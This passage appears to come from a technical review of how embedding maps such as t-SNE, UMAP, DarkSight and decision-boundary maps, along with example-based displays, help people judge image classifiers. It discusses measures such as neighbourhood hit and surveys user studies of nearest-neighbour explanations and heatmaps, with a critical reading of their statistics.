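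Training raised the figure for the digits to 98.36%. The figure for the house numbers, which are harder to tell apart, rose from 20.94% to 67%. The improvement over an untrained network is therefore better evidence of learning than the final figure, and a designer can easily print both.

How well classes separate on a plot also depends on which layer is mapped. In the trained house-number network, the neighbourhood hit was 52.78% for the first hidden layer and 67% for the last. A fair comparison between classifiers therefore needs maps of equivalent layers. *Multi-paradigm Vision Transformer ensemble with regional attention and MLP meta-fusion* (2026) compares three skin-lesion classifiers with an ensemble that combines them, but it maps feature vectors for the three and softmax probabilities for the ensemble. Softmax pushes confident predictions towards 0 and 1, so the ensemble's classes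 could look more compact even if its decisions were no better.

Maps of training images usually show clearer separation than maps of new ones. For the convolutional network on house numbers, the neighbourhood hit was 93.83% on training images and 85.02% on test images, and accuracy was 99.9% and 93.76% respectively. Rauber and colleagues suggest that a large gap between the two maps can reveal overfitting, where a network has adapted to its training images in ways that don't carry over to new ones. They also noticed two training images of a 7 that lay beside the cluster of 1s, although the network labelled both correctly. The head had apparently learned to separate images with similar features. They read this as another possible sign of overfitting, but warn against drawing conclusions from so few points.

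Whether points are coloured by true or predicted label determines which mistakes a viewer can see. With true labels, a cat that the classifier calls a dog may appear as a cat-coloured dot in the dog cluster. With predicted labels, the same dot has the dog colour, which hides the error and makes the map look cleaner. But true labels alone can also mislead, because a dot of the wrong colour for its cluster may be an image that the classifier labels correctly, like the two 7s. Rauber and colleagues solved this by colouring the points by true class and drawing errors as triangles in the colour of the wrong prediction. *Robust slice-level stroke classification in non-contrast head CT via structural consistency regularization* (2026) similarly uses dots for correct predictions and crosses for errors.

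The house-number maps also showed each digit as two clusters. Rauber and colleagues looked at the pictures and found dark digits on light backgrounds in one cluster and light digits on dark backgrounds in the other. They suspected that this difference made the task unnecessarily hard, so they converted every picture to show only edges and trained the networks again. Accuracy rose by 3.96 percentage points for the fully connected network and 0.65 for the convolutional one, and the double clusters disappeared. This is much stronger evidence for their suspicion than the map alone, but the conversion also removes other information, so the experiment doesn't prove that all of the improvement came from removing the light-dark difference.

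### Does separation predict accuracy?

In *Projections as Visual Aids for Classification System Design*, Rauber, Falcão and Telea (2017) asked whether a map can predict how well a classifier will do before anyone builds it. They used hand-designed measurements, such as descriptions of colour and texture, instead of a network's feature vectors. They held out a third of each collection for testing and tried three kinds of classifier: nearest neighbours, random forests and support vector machines, which can draw curved boundaries between classes.

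One of their four collections, Madelon, is artificial. It has two classes of equal size and 500 measurements, of which only 20 help to tell the classes apart. The other three contain photographs of ten subjects (Corel), images of skin lesions, and microscope images of parasites mixed with impurities. The table combines their results with those of the 2016 study. All neighbourhood hits are for test images.

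| Collection | Classifier | Neighbourhood hit | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Fully connected network | 98% | 98.5% |
| House numbers | Convolutional network | 85% | 93.8% |
| House numbers | Fully connected network | 67% | 77.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional network | 53% | 79.2% |
| Corel photographs | Random forest | 83% | 91.8% |
| Parasites and impurities | Support vector machine | 68% | 92.7% |
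| Skin lesions | Support vector machine | 62% | 77.7% |
| Madelon, all 500 measurements | Random forest | 51% | 66.2% |
| Madelon, 20 selected measurements | Random forest | 74% | 88.9% |

Accuracy tends to be higher where the classes are more separate, but the relationship is loose. The maps for the parasites and the fully connected house-number network have almost the same neighbourhood hit, but the classifiers' accuracies differ by 15 points. The CIFAR-10 map looks worse than that house-number map, yet the CIFAR-10 classifier is slightly more accurate.

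The neighbourhood hit depends on the sizes of the classes. About 64% of the skin lesions are benign, so if the two classes were mixed at random, the average hit would still be 0.64² + 0.36², or about 54%. The measured 62% is only slightly better. Always answering "benign" would also give 64% accuracy, so an accuracy of 77.7% is less impressive than it sounds.

Madelon is a milder version of the example with 4,096 numbers. With all 500 measurements, the irrelevant ones dominated the distances and the map showed no separation. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which depends on the same distances, classified only 54.9% of the test set correctly. When the researchers used the training labels to choose the 20 most useful measurements, its accuracy rose to 88.6% and the classes separated on the map.

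The parasite images are a more direct example of a classifier separating classes that overlap on the plot. The impurities, which made up almost 60% of the collection, were spread over nearly the entire plot. Leaving them out raised the accuracy of the nearest-neighbour classifier from 82.3% to 89.5%, but raised that of the support vector machine only from 92.7% to 94.6%, because the support vector machine had already separated most impurities from the parasites. The plot was a better guide to the performance of the nearest-neighbour classifier, which uses distances.

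From such cases, Rauber, Falcão and Telea conclude that visible overlap doesn't prove that a task is hard, and that good separation is much stronger evidence that a task is easy. The 2016 study describes the same asymmetry. Both studies rely on a few selected collections, so they can't show how often the rule fails. The rule is also about how hard the task is, not how well a finished classifier performs. The untrained digit network's features were separated well enough that training a good head on them would be easy, but its actual head was useless.

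The neighbourhood hit has an advantage over the silhouette score when a class forms several compact groups, like the dark and light house numbers. The silhouette score for that class can be low even if no other class overlaps with it. The neighbourhood hit can still be high, because each point's nearest neighbours belong to its own class.

### Maps made with the help of labels

Clear separation is evidence about a task only if the labels were not used to make the map. For the skin lesions, Rauber, Falcão and Telea used the training labels to choose the 20 measurements that best distinguished benign from malignant lesions. The neighbourhood hit of the training map rose from 64.9% to 72.4%, but that of the test map hardly changed (62.4% to 62.6%). The improved training map would have been a poor guide to accuracy, which fell from 77.7% to 74.9% for the support vector machine and rose from 73.7%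 to 77.7% for the nearest-neighbour classifier.

Using the labels to select features can even make classes separate on a plot when there is no real difference between them. A teaching exercise in *Hands-on training about overfitting* starts with random data and randomly assigned classes, selects the ten features that correlate most with the classes, and makes a t-SNE plot from them. The two classes separate on the plot, though imperfectly.

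If 100 images have 10,000 random features each, and half the images are assigned to each class at random, about ten features will by chance have a correlation of at least 0.32 with the class. On each of these features, the two class averages will differ by more than two-thirds of a standard deviation. Together, the ten features put the classes more than two standard deviations apart. A linear rule could then classify about 86% of these images correctly, but only half of any new images. t-SNE never receives the labels in this procedure, so a caption could truthfully call the plot unsupervised.

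Supervised UMAP uses labels explicitly. It builds the usual neighbour graph, then multiplies the weight of every link between images with different labels by e^(−2.5/(1 − α)), where α controls how strongly the labels count. At α = 0.5, a link between classes keeps only 0.7% of its weight, and even at α = 0 it keeps only 8%. As a result, images of the same class end up close together on the map and the classes move apart.

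Zhang, Ding and Jin (2026), in *A Comparative Study of UMAP and Other Dimensionality Reduction Methods*, measured how much of this separation carries over to new images. They used UMAP to map 60,000 Fashion-MNIST training images, then placed 10,000 test images on the finished maps without using the test images' labels. A nearest-neighbour classifier predicted each test image's class from its position. They repeated the test with simulated two-class data in which only 10 of 500 features affected the class.

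| Data and input to the classifier | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing, original pixels | 8.0% | 14.6% |
| Clothing, supervised UMAP | 1.8% | 16.2% |
| Clothing, ordinary UMAP | 14.5% | 24.7% |
| Clothing, t-SNE | 9.2% | 50.4% |
| Simulated, original features | 22.3% | 45.1% |
| Simulated, supervised UMAP | 3.3% | 44.7% |
| Simulated, ordinary UMAP | 24.3% | 49.0% |
| Simulated, t-SNE | 24.2% | 49.5% |

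On the supervised map of the clothing pictures, the error rate was nine times as high for test images as for training images. The classifier that used the original pixels, without a map, also did worse on new images. On the simulated data, the supervised map separated the training points almost perfectly, but new points landed in the wrong class nearly as often as they would by guessing.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that supervised UMAP performs well for classification, and the clothing results support this. Its test error was 8.5 points lower than ordinary UMAP's, so the labels helped arrange new images. But the training map is a poor guide to how well the classes separate, so a designer who uses supervised UMAP should plot the test images and state their error rate.

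The t-SNE result for clothing needs more caution. Zhang and colleagues attribute the high test error to t-SNE's lack of a rule for placing new images. But they also say they mapped the training and test images together and separated them afterwards. t-SNE would then have treated both sets alike, so test images should have landed among training images of the same class about as reliably as training images did. The increase in error from 9.2% to 50.4% would be easier to explain if the two sets had been mapped separately, because the same class can end up in different places on different maps.

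Another of their simulations suggests the same thing. Its features came from two clouds of points, and the average test error was 51.0% for t-SNE, compared with 30.4% for ordinary UMAP. The standard error over 100 datasets was 2.3 points, so the standard deviation across datasets was about 23 points. The error would vary this much if the test clouds sometimes lined up with the matching training clouds and sometimes with the opposite ones. Until someone checks the code or repeats the experiment, the 50.4% is weak evidence against t-SNE.

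### Maps of predicted probabilities

To show a classifier's decisions, a designer can map the output of the head instead of its input. Xu, Park and colleagues (2018) built DarkSight to do this, in *Interpreting Deep Classifiers by Visual Distillation of Dark Knowledge*. "Dark knowledge" is the information in the full list of predicted probabilities, beyond the winning label. Suppose a classifier gives one image 0.95 for "cat" and 0.03 for "dog", and another 0.95 for "cat" and 0.03 for "car". The confidence is the same for both images, but the second prediction is stranger.

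DarkSight gives every class a hill on the plane. At position y, the map's own probability for class k is

P(k | y) = wₖhₖ(y) / Σⱼ wⱼhⱼ(y)

where hₖ(y) is the height of that class's hill and wₖ is a weight for how common the class is. The software moves the points and adjusts the hills together until the probabilities at each point match the classifier's probabilities for that image as closely as possible. It measures the mismatch with a symmetric version of the Kullback-Leibler divergence used in t-SNE.

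For example, suppose the hills for "cat" and "dog" have equal weight, their centres are 4 units apart, and each has height 1/(1 + r²/2)² at distance r from its centre. An image that the classifier rates as equally likely to be either belongs midway between the centres. At a point one unit from the cat centre and three from the dog centre, the heights are 0.444 and 0.033, so an image that the classifier gives a 0.93 probability of being a cat belongs there. However, Liu and colleagues showed that on a t-SNE map of feature vectors, an ambiguous image tends to end up inside one of the clusters.

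Xu and colleagues compared DarkSight with t-SNE on networks trained for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar collection with a hundred classes. They applied t-SNE to the probabilities, the raw scores and the last feature layer. DarkSight placed confident predictions near the centres of clusters, while t-SNE tended to scatter confident and uncertain ones throughout. On DarkSight's CIFAR-10 map, a curve of points joined planes to birds, and the predicted probabilities changed smoothly along it. One stretch of the curve contained 38 images that were hard for the network to classify as either. t-SNE crowded these images into a small area and almost hid the transition.

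These demonstrations are useful, but the researchers judged the maps by the same four principles they had used to design DarkSight. One principle requires confidence to fall from the centre of a cluster outwards, which t-SNE doesn't try to achieve.

Researchers still commonly apply t-SNE to probabilities. *Respiratory Disease Classification Using NMF-Enhanced Log-Mel Spectrograms and Convolutional Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) does this for five classifiers of breathing sounds and compares how compact and separate their clusters are, though it describes the plots as qualitative. Compactness is a doubtful basis for comparing classifiers because overconfidence alone can produce tight clusters.

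DarkSight places images by the classifier's probabilities, whether or not they are accurate, so overconfidence tightens its clusters too. A cat image that the classifier confidently labels as a dog lies in the middle of the dog cluster, and the mistake is visible only if the points are coloured by true label. Since every class has its own hill of probability on the plot, even a classifier with many errors can produce neat clusters.

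DarkSight also loses much of the information in the feature vectors. Two images with the same probabilities belong in the same place, however different they look. If a network labelled dark and light house numbers with the same probabilities, DarkSight could not show the split that Rauber and colleagues found on their maps. A feature map shows different kinds of image within a class better than DarkSight does, though DarkSight is more useful for finding which classes a network gives similar probabilities.

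### Maps with decision boundaries

Another approach keeps the feature vectors but colours each position in the background by the label the classifier's head would give it. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2022) trained two networks for this in *DeepVisualInsight*. One turns a feature vector into a position on the plane, and the other turns any position back into a feature vector, which the head then labels. The background has a different colour for each class and is white where the two highest scores are nearly equal. A dot in the cat colour on a background in the dog colour is a cat image that the classifier labels as a dog.

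The method needs examples that lie on the boundaries to draw them well. It takes two images with different predicted labels and blends them, for instance 35% of the first and 65% of the second. If the blend still gets the first image's label, the method adds more of the second image, and it keeps halving the interval until the two highest scores are almost equal. Ten steps locate the boundary to within about a thousandth of the distance between the images. The training is then meant to keep each image close to its nearest boundary examples on the plane, as well as to its nearest neighbours.

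Yang and colleagues designed the method to follow a classifier through training, so it also keeps successive maps similar. In one demonstration, they trained a CIFAR-10 classifier on adversarial images, which contain small changes designed to cause mistakes. Over three rounds, its accuracy on adversarial images rose from 51.3% to 68.8%, while its accuracy on ordinary test images fell from 92.3% to 89.9%. They used the maps to track one test image of a cat and the ten adversarial images closest to it, all of dogs. As the adversarial images moved into the dog region, the cat image moved there too. The accuracy figures already show the trade-off, but the maps also show a specific image affected by it.

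The background is only indirect evidence of where the classifier's boundaries lie. Its colour at a dot is the label the classifier gives to a reconstructed feature vector, which can differ from the original. If the reconstruction is poor, a correctly classified image can appear on the wrong side of a boundary. The reconstructed vectors also cover only a two-dimensional surface in a space of perhaps hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so two classes whose regions do not touch on the map may share a boundary elsewhere in that space.

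The shape of the regions also depends on the method used to flatten the data, not only on the classifier. *Visual Analytics of Multidimensional Projections for Constructing Classifier Decision Boundary Maps* (Espadoto, Rodrigues and Telea, 2019) points out that different methods give very different layouts. A jagged border or an isolated patch of colour may therefore come from the flattening method rather than the classifier. A designer can check the background by comparing its colour at each dot with the label the classifier gives that image. Frequent disagreement means the boundaries are unreliable, but agreement at the dots doesn't confirm the colours in the empty areas between them.

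## Experiments in which people judge a classifier from examples

Researchers study what viewers conclude about a classifier by asking people to judge it with and without a display. In most experiments on examples, a person sees an image and the label a classifier gave it, and decides whether the label is right.

### What people predict without examples

In *Mental models of AI-based systems* (Bos, Glasgow and colleagues, 2019), people predicted an image classifier's results without any explanation. They received feedback over 137 trials and were right 69% of the time at the start.

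A participant may not need to know anything about the classifier to reach such a score. In the later baseball experiment by Glasgow and colleagues, 70% of the classifier's labels were right, so a participant could have scored 70% by always predicting the correct label. Anyone who assumes that a classifier labels images as people do would make roughly those predictions.

Mueller (2020), in *Cognitive Anthropomorphism of AI*, calls this assumption cognitive anthropomorphism. Bos and colleagues had proposed a similar idea, "effective anthropomorphism", because treating a classifier like a person can be a useful first guess. Mueller's paper, a commentary with no new experiment, compares decades of findings on how people categorize things with the behaviour of image classifiers, and lists where the guess fails. People rely heavily on three-dimensional shape, so they usually recognise an object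 that is rotated or set against an unusual background, but either change can mislead a classifier. People can also tell that a blurred shape is a human being, while the same blur can severely impair a classifier.

Labels can mislead people too. Many classifiers learn the thousand ImageNet categories, which include more than a hundred breeds of dog but no plain "dog". A person unsure of a dog's breed would say "dog", but such a classifier has to name a breed even when the dog is unfamiliar. Mueller points out that an answer like "Chesapeake Bay retriever" suggests a precision the classifier may not have.

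Mueller recommends training users with examples from the boundary where a classifier begins to fail, rather than mainly with examples it handles well. This supports including difficult images in displays, but it isn't evidence that people learn from them.

### Checking labels against photographs of leaves

The largest benefit from examples appears in *How Do Visual Explanations Foster End Users' Appropriate Trust in Machine Learning?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2020). The participants were 33 employees of an American national laboratory, about half of whom worked with data or machine learning. A linear support vector machine labeled leaves from ten species. For each leaf, participants chose whether to follow the classifier's label and then learned whether it was correct. The study counted following a correct label or rejecting a wrong one as appropriate trust.

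To choose the examples, the software linked each leaf to its nearest neighbours in the classifier's representation. Starting from the new leaf, it followed the links through leaves of the predicted species until it reached leaves of other species. A participant therefore saw typical members of the predicted species and the closest alternatives. The examples appeared in a grid with one column per species, in a tree, or in a graph of linked leaves. In one session they were photographs, and in another they were rose charts, round diagrams whose petals show the 14 measurements the classifier used. Each participant also worked without examples.

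The classifier was 71% accurate overall and right on 20 of the 27 leaves in each condition, so someone who always followed it would have made good decisions 74% of the time. With photographs, participants made good decisions almost every time. They followed fewer wrong labels and rejected fewer correct ones than without examples. The layout of the photographs made little difference to decisions, although participants found the grid more helpful than the tree or graph. With rose charts, the tree led to better decisions than the grid.

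The experiment by Yang and colleagues is strong evidence that examples can help people catch errors, but weaker evidence that participants learned anything about the classifier. The photographs were labeled by species, so a participant could identify a leaf by comparing it with them and then check whether the classifier agreed. The experiment also had no condition with randomly chosen photographs of each species, so we can't tell how much the method of choosing examples contributed to the result.

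### Nearest neighbours of everyday objects and dogs

*The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation scores* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) compared examples with heatmaps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly matter for its label. The classifier was ResNet-34, a convolutional network that labels 73% of ImageNet images correctly. The results cover 161 people who judged labels for ImageNet pictures of all kinds and 159 who judged labels for dog breeds, excluding those who failed a set of easy questions.

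All participants saw the image, the predicted label and the classifier's confidence. One group saw nothing else, three each saw a different kind of heatmap, and one saw the image's three nearest neighbours, the training images of the predicted class with the closest feature vectors. When the classifier called a bee-eater a lorikeet, for instance, this last group saw the three most similar lorikeets and could notice the mistake from the lorikeets' blue and orange pattern.

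| Shown with the label and confidence | Correct decisions, ImageNet | Correct decisions, dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| GradCAM heatmap | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal perturbation heatmap | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Heatmap from a separate network | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three nearest neighbours | 76.1% | 57.2% |

GradCAM calculates its heatmap from activity in the classifier's last convolutional layer. Extremal perturbation searches for the pixels that most increase the classifier's confidence in the label. The separate network finds the most prominent object in a picture and has no access to the classifier.

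On ImageNet, people shown the neighbours did significantly better than people shown GradCAM or the separate network's heatmap. They beat people shown confidence alone by 3.6 points, but this is only about twice the standard error, and Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen do not report it as significant. On dog images, people shown the neighbours did significantly worse than people shown confidence alone.

Before each question, every participant, including those in the first row, saw a short definition of the predicted class and three random training images from it. The network had classified all three images correctly with a confidence of at least 0.9. The experiment therefore tested what similar images add to confidently classified ones. It can't show how much either kind helps compared with no examples.

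The mix of test images also affects the scores. The network labelled a third of the images correctly, made natural errors on another third, and was wrong on the last third, which were adversarial images. Someone who rejected every label would have scored about 67%, better than any group did on the dogs. On adversarial ImageNet pictures, the neighbours group did best, getting 75.1% correct, about 4 points more than people shown only the network's confidence. On adversarial dogs, adding neighbours or heatmaps tended to make people accept the wrong breed.

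In a follow-up with 11 machine learning researchers, the ImageNet result was 76.7% for the six who saw neighbours and 68.0% for the five who saw GradCAM. The difference is in the same direction as among lay people, but 11 participants are too few to establish that experts benefit equally.

### What viewers already know

Most people can tell a bee-eater from a lorikeet when they see both, but not one breed of mountain dog from another. This difference in knowledge may explain why neighbours helped on ImageNet and hurt on dogs. Ford and Keane (2022), in *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, tested the effect of knowledge by having 96 native English speakers each judge both familiar and unfamiliar numerals. The familiar numerals came from MNIST and the unfamiliar ones from a similar collection in Kannada, an Indian script.

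A convolutional network, trained separately on each collection, was about 96% accurate on both. For each script, the researchers selected 12 correct and 9 wrong labels and showed three nearest neighbours with each. Participants first saw an average image of every numeral with its name, then rated how correct each label was on a scale from 1 to 5.

Participants recognised almost all correct labels as correct for familiar numerals, and 90% for Kannada. They spotted 77% of errors in the familiar script but only 43% in Kannada. They didn't seem to notice that the examples weren't helping them enough with Kannada errors, since they rated those examples slightly more helpful than the ones shown with familiar errors (3.71 against 3.49 out of 5). They also spent about 15 seconds on an error in either script.

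The same people judged both scripts, so differences between groups of participants can't explain this result. However, none of them could read Kannada. Ford and Keane matched the two sets of images on a measure of visual similarity, but some of the Kannada errors may still be harder for anyone to see. Testing Kannada readers as well would show whether the result comes from unfamiliarity with the script or from the images themselves.

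The experiment also had no condition without neighbours, so it can't show whether they helped. Ford and Keane describe earlier experiments by Kenny and colleagues (2021) that included such a condition but used only MNIST digits. People who saw neighbours still recognised wrong labels as wrong, but rated them as less wrong than people who saw none did. Neighbours made no such difference to ratings of correct labels. So examples can make errors look more reasonable even in a familiar subject.

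People can sometimes use examples even when they don't know the subject. The leaf classifier's users were not botanists, but they caught nearly all its errors when they saw photographs, probably because their display included other species. In the dog experiment, by contrast, a mislabeled Bernese mountain dog appeared next to Gordon setters, and participants saw no mountain dogs that might have matched it better. A display for people who don't know the subject should probably include the nearest images from competing classes, each with its true label.

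No experiment has tested this explanation directly, and one result counts against it. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* summarises an earlier study that used simple sketches from the QuickDraw collection. Typical examples of a class improved people's understanding of the system and their assessment of what it could do, but comparative examples from other classes didn't. The explanations had an effect only when the system had misclassified a drawing. Participants in the leaf study saw both typical and competing examples and received feedback after every decision, so the examples of competing species may not have been enough on their own.

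### How often the classifier is wrong

Some displays make people more willing to accept the classifier's labels, right or wrong. This raises their score when most labels are correct and lowers it when many are wrong, so two experiments can rank the same displays differently just because they include different shares of errors.

*Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen, 2022) shows the effect in its results. The researchers analysed the decisions of 709 people, about 60 for each combination of display and image collection. Each person judged 30 labels for either ImageNet pictures or photographs of 200 bird species. For each classifier, the researchers drew equal numbers of correct and wrong labels.

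One group of participants saw only a label and confidence from ResNet-50, a larger relative of ResNet-34. Another group used a nearest-neighbour classifier, which picks the most common label among the 20 training images with the closest feature vectors. This group saw up to five of those images that had the chosen label. Two more groups used new classifiers that compare parts of images. These classifiers take the 50 nearest training images, divide every picture into 49 patches, and rerank the 50 by how well five pairs of patches match. They then pick the most common label among the top 20, and boxes on the pictures show which patches they matched.

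The table shows the results on birds for three of the groups. CHM-Corr is one of the classifiers that match parts. The nearest-neighbour group's acceptance rate can be calculated from its other two results. The last column shows what each score would be if only 15% of labels were wrong.

| Display for bird labels | Correct labels accepted | Wrong labels rejected | Score, half wrong | Score, 15% wrong |
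|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, label and confidence | 89.9% | 41.2% | 65.5% | 83% |
| Nearest neighbours | 96.3% | 33.2% | 64.8% | 87% |
| CHM-Corr, matched parts | 86.0% | 53.5% | 69.7% | 81% |

People in the experiment were most accurate when shown matched parts. If 15% of the labels were wrong, which is close to these classifiers' error rates on birds, people shown matched parts would be the least accurate, and people shown plain neighbours would be the most accurate. Accepting every label would then be right 85% of the time, more often than people using two of the three displays. These estimates assume that people would behave the same way if they saw fewer wrong labels, which the experiment didn't test.

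Plain neighbours gave the higher overall score, but people who saw them accepted two-thirds of the wrong labels, while people who saw matched parts accepted fewer than half. Matched parts may therefore be preferable when a missed error does much more harm than an unnecessary check. Researchers can make this difference clear by reporting the two kinds of mistake separately.

The same reversal occurs in the dog experiment. When Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen left out the adversarial images and weighted the rest by how common they are in the full collection, the people who saw neighbours did best, with 82.9% correct decisions. A simple rule that accepts every label above a fixed confidence scored 81.1%. Every kind of explanation except the heatmap from the separate network made people accept more labels.

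The share of errors therefore explains much of the disagreement between these results. It matters even more for newer networks, because they make fewer errors on standard tests than ResNet-34 or ResNet-50. It doesn't explain why the leaf photographs helped, since they reduced both kinds of mistake.

### Examples from the classifier's features

The disagreement may also come from how closely the examples reflect what the classifier does. However, the experiments give little evidence that neighbours chosen using the classifier's own feature vectors are the most useful for checking labels.

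In the leaf experiment, the rose charts showed exactly the measurements that the classifier used, but people made much better decisions with photographs. Yang and colleagues suggest that photographs are easier to understand and show more than the 14 measurements. They also hid the meanings of the measurements to avoid overwhelming people, which put the charts at a disadvantage. Both displays showed the same leaves, so the result only shows how to depict examples, not how to choose them.

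The two ImageNet experiments had broadly similar results. The neighbours in the 2021 experiment came from the classifier's features, but ResNet-34 doesn't choose labels by looking up neighbours. In the 2022 experiment, the neighbours shown to people had voted for the label. People who saw this more faithful display made 75.8% correct decisions, the lowest rate among the six displays that Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen tested on ImageNet. People who saw only ResNet-50's label and confidence made 81.6% correct decisions. However, the groups judged different classifiers on different images, so ResNet-50's errors may have been easier to spot.

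Faithful neighbours could make errors harder to catch because they reflect the classifier's confusions. If a network gives two similar birds nearly the same feature vector, a search for neighbours will find the images in the wrong class that look most like the query image. Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen show a flycatcher that both the nearest-neighbour classifier and CHM-Corr mislabelled. All four people who saw plain neighbours accepted the label, and all three who saw matched parts rejected it. The researchers picked this case as an illustration, but they also compared the two kinds of display and found that plain neighbours were less varied.

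In their cleanest comparison, some people saw a part-matching classifier's examples with the boxes, and others saw the same kind of examples without them. On birds, the boxes raised correct decisions from 65.7% to 69.7% for CHM-Corr and from 64.1% to 67.6% for the other classifier, EMD-Corr. On ImageNet, they made no significant difference. Boxes show people what to compare, which brings an image closer to what Mann calls an exemplar, and people who don't know birds probably need that help more. But people who saw boxes also rejected more correct labels. Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen suggest that boxes on irrelevant background may have made participants doubt the classifier, so some of the gain may come from participants being more suspicious in general.

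Isolating the effect of features would require showing two groups the same labels, one with neighbours from the classifier's own features and the other with neighbours from an unrelated network. None of these experiments did this. They also don't show how much features matter when people predict a label instead of checking it. People can check a label if they know what the image shows, but to predict an error they need to know which images the classifier treats as similar. Glasgow and colleagues gave people this harder task, using neighbours taken from a t-SNE map.

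### Learning which features matter

Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, asked 240 people which attributes of an image a classifier uses, a question that can't be answered just by recognising an object. The researchers knew the correct answers because they wrote a program that generates artificial images, lets researchers tie chosen attributes to the label, and measures how much each attribute matters to the model.

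The baseline display let people compare various images with the classifier's predictions. It worked better than concept-based explanations and about as well as counterfactual explanations, which show an altered image that gets a different prediction, though counterfactuals helped people identify some of the attributes more accurately. The counterfactuals came from an invertible neural network, which can also run backwards to turn its internal numbers into an image.

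This is the best evidence that people can learn something about the classifier itself from real inputs and its predictions on them. It may not carry over fully to photographs, because attributes in photographs often vary together, like the hammer and the workbench, while researchers can vary them independently in artificial images. Sixt and colleagues argue that researchers should measure how well people reason about a model's biases instead of relying only on technical scores or substitute tasks.

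In *Interactivity x Explainability*, Panigrahi, Jinturkar and colleagues (2025) studied whether people would use examples better if they could interact with them. They interviewed 24 people with different levels of experience in birdwatching and machine learning. The participants tried heatmaps, concept lists and prototypes for a bird classifier. The prototypes were small regions of training images that resembled parts of the new image, whereas MMD-critic selects whole images. Each kind of explanation came in a fixed version and three interactive ones.

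In the first interactive version, a slider removed the less important prototypes. One participant liked that this version ranked the similarity scores, which saved the work of comparing them. The second version named the part of the bird under the pointer. The third let users change features of the bird, such as the colour of a wing, and see how the prediction and the prototypes changed. Six features with two options each gave 64 possible birds. Across the three kinds of explanation, half the participants found this version overwhelming, and one complained that too much happened at once when new prototypes appeared. To cope, participants changed one feature at a time in 61 of 72 trials.

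Overall, participants preferred the version with names to the fixed one, but they didn't rate any version as significantly better for understanding the model. These ratings covered all three kinds of explanation, so they don't show how prototypes compare with heatmaps. The explanations were mock-ups, and the study didn't measure how accurately people judged a classifier. Panigrahi and colleagues recommend starting with a clear fixed display and adding controls that change one thing at a time. Users might still keep editing until the result fits what they already believed, a risk the researchers raise.

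### Examples sorted by confidence quartile

No controlled experiment on quartile displays is known, though one may exist. The closest is probably the experiment by Sixt and colleagues, because its baseline also showed several images with the classifier's predictions. But they compared that baseline with other kinds of explanation, so their result can't show whether sorting images by confidence is better than showing them in random order. *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022) also has an example condition, which shows ten images that the model assigned to one class, and compares it with lists of concepts.

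Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen used confidence in several ways but didn't test a sorted display. The random images that all participants saw before each question resemble the top row of a quartile grid for one class, except that they were all correctly classified. No group saw low-confidence images instead, so the experiment can't show whether the lower rows would help.

They also chose test images by confidence. Neighbours were the most effective display for the images the researchers called easy and hard, but not for those with a confidence between 0.4 and 0.6. The researchers examined images from this middle group that people shown neighbours had misjudged, and found that about 63% had debatable true labels. Doubtful labels, which Booth and colleagues found among confident errors, could therefore affect the middle rows of a grid too.

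Confidence helps people decide about individual images, at least in familiar subjects. At natural frequencies on ImageNet, people who saw the label and confidence made 84.8% correct decisions, compared with 80.8% for a fixed confidence threshold. Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen also let the classifier decide the images it was most confident about and gave people the rest. Averaged over four classifiers, this raised accuracy on ImageNet from 85.8% to 87.9%, but on birds it made almost no difference (86.8% both ways). Ranking by confidence can therefore show which images are worth having people check, provided they know the subject. But people who see a few images from each quartile may still form an incorrect picture of the classifier.

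The size of the grid could also be a problem. Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen showed at most five neighbours because earlier work had found that explanations with ten or more images were hard for users to interpret. A grid with four rows of four images has 16. Its rows may make it easier to read than an unsorted set of that size. Researchers could test this by showing one group the sorted grid and another group the same 16 images in random order, with the same labels and confidence scores. To cover the grid's main uses, both groups would need to estimate the classifier's accuracy, predict its labels for new images, and identify a feature that the researchers had deliberately trained it to use.

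## Experiments in which people read embedding plots

An embedding plot can help people judge a classifier even if they never see the plot, because a designer can use it to find images that the network treats as similar. Glasgow and colleagues used a t-SNE map this way in their 2022 baseball experiment, which is probably the most direct test of whether map neighbours help people predict a classifier's labels. Other researchers have shown people the maps themselves.

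### Predicting labels from map neighbours

Glasgow and colleagues recruited 149 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Two-thirds had no experience with image classifiers. Each person saw 60 photographs in three blocks of 20. For every photograph, they said whether it had to do with baseball, predicted whether the classifier would call it baseball, and rated how confident they were in that prediction. They then learned the classifier's answer.

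One group saw single photographs in all three blocks. The other group saw single photographs in the first block, then in the second and third blocks also saw each photograph's four nearest neighbours on a t-SNE map of the 4,096-number feature vectors. Every block had ten baseball photographs and ten others, and the classifier was right on 14 of the 20.

| Block | Correct predictions, single photographs | Correct predictions, neighbours from block 2 | Own labels correct, single photographs | Own labels correct, neighbours from block 2 |
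|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.0 of 20 | 12.3 of 20 | about 98% | 98.9% |
| 2 | 13.4 of 20 | 13.9 of 20 | about 98% | 92.4% |
| 3 | 12.8 of 20 | 14.3 of 20 | about 98% | 93.4% |

The groups predicted about equally well in the first block, when their task was the same, so the neighbours very probably caused the difference of 1.5 photographs in the last block. But someone who always predicted that the classifier would be right would have scored 14, clearly better than the group without neighbours and almost as good as the group with them. The reported test results imply a standard error of about 0.2 photographs for each group's average, so it isn't certain that people with neighbours do better than this simple rule.

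The rule is hard to beat because predicting an error can lower the score as well as raise it. If a person labels every photograph correctly, each error they correctly predict adds one to the score of 14, and each false alarm subtracts one. Someone who predicts four errors and is right about two still scores 14. People who weren't shown neighbours must have raised more false alarms than they caught errors, while people who were shown them roughly broke even. In ordinary use the classifier was right over 90% of the time, so there would be fewer errors to catch, and breaking even would be harder.

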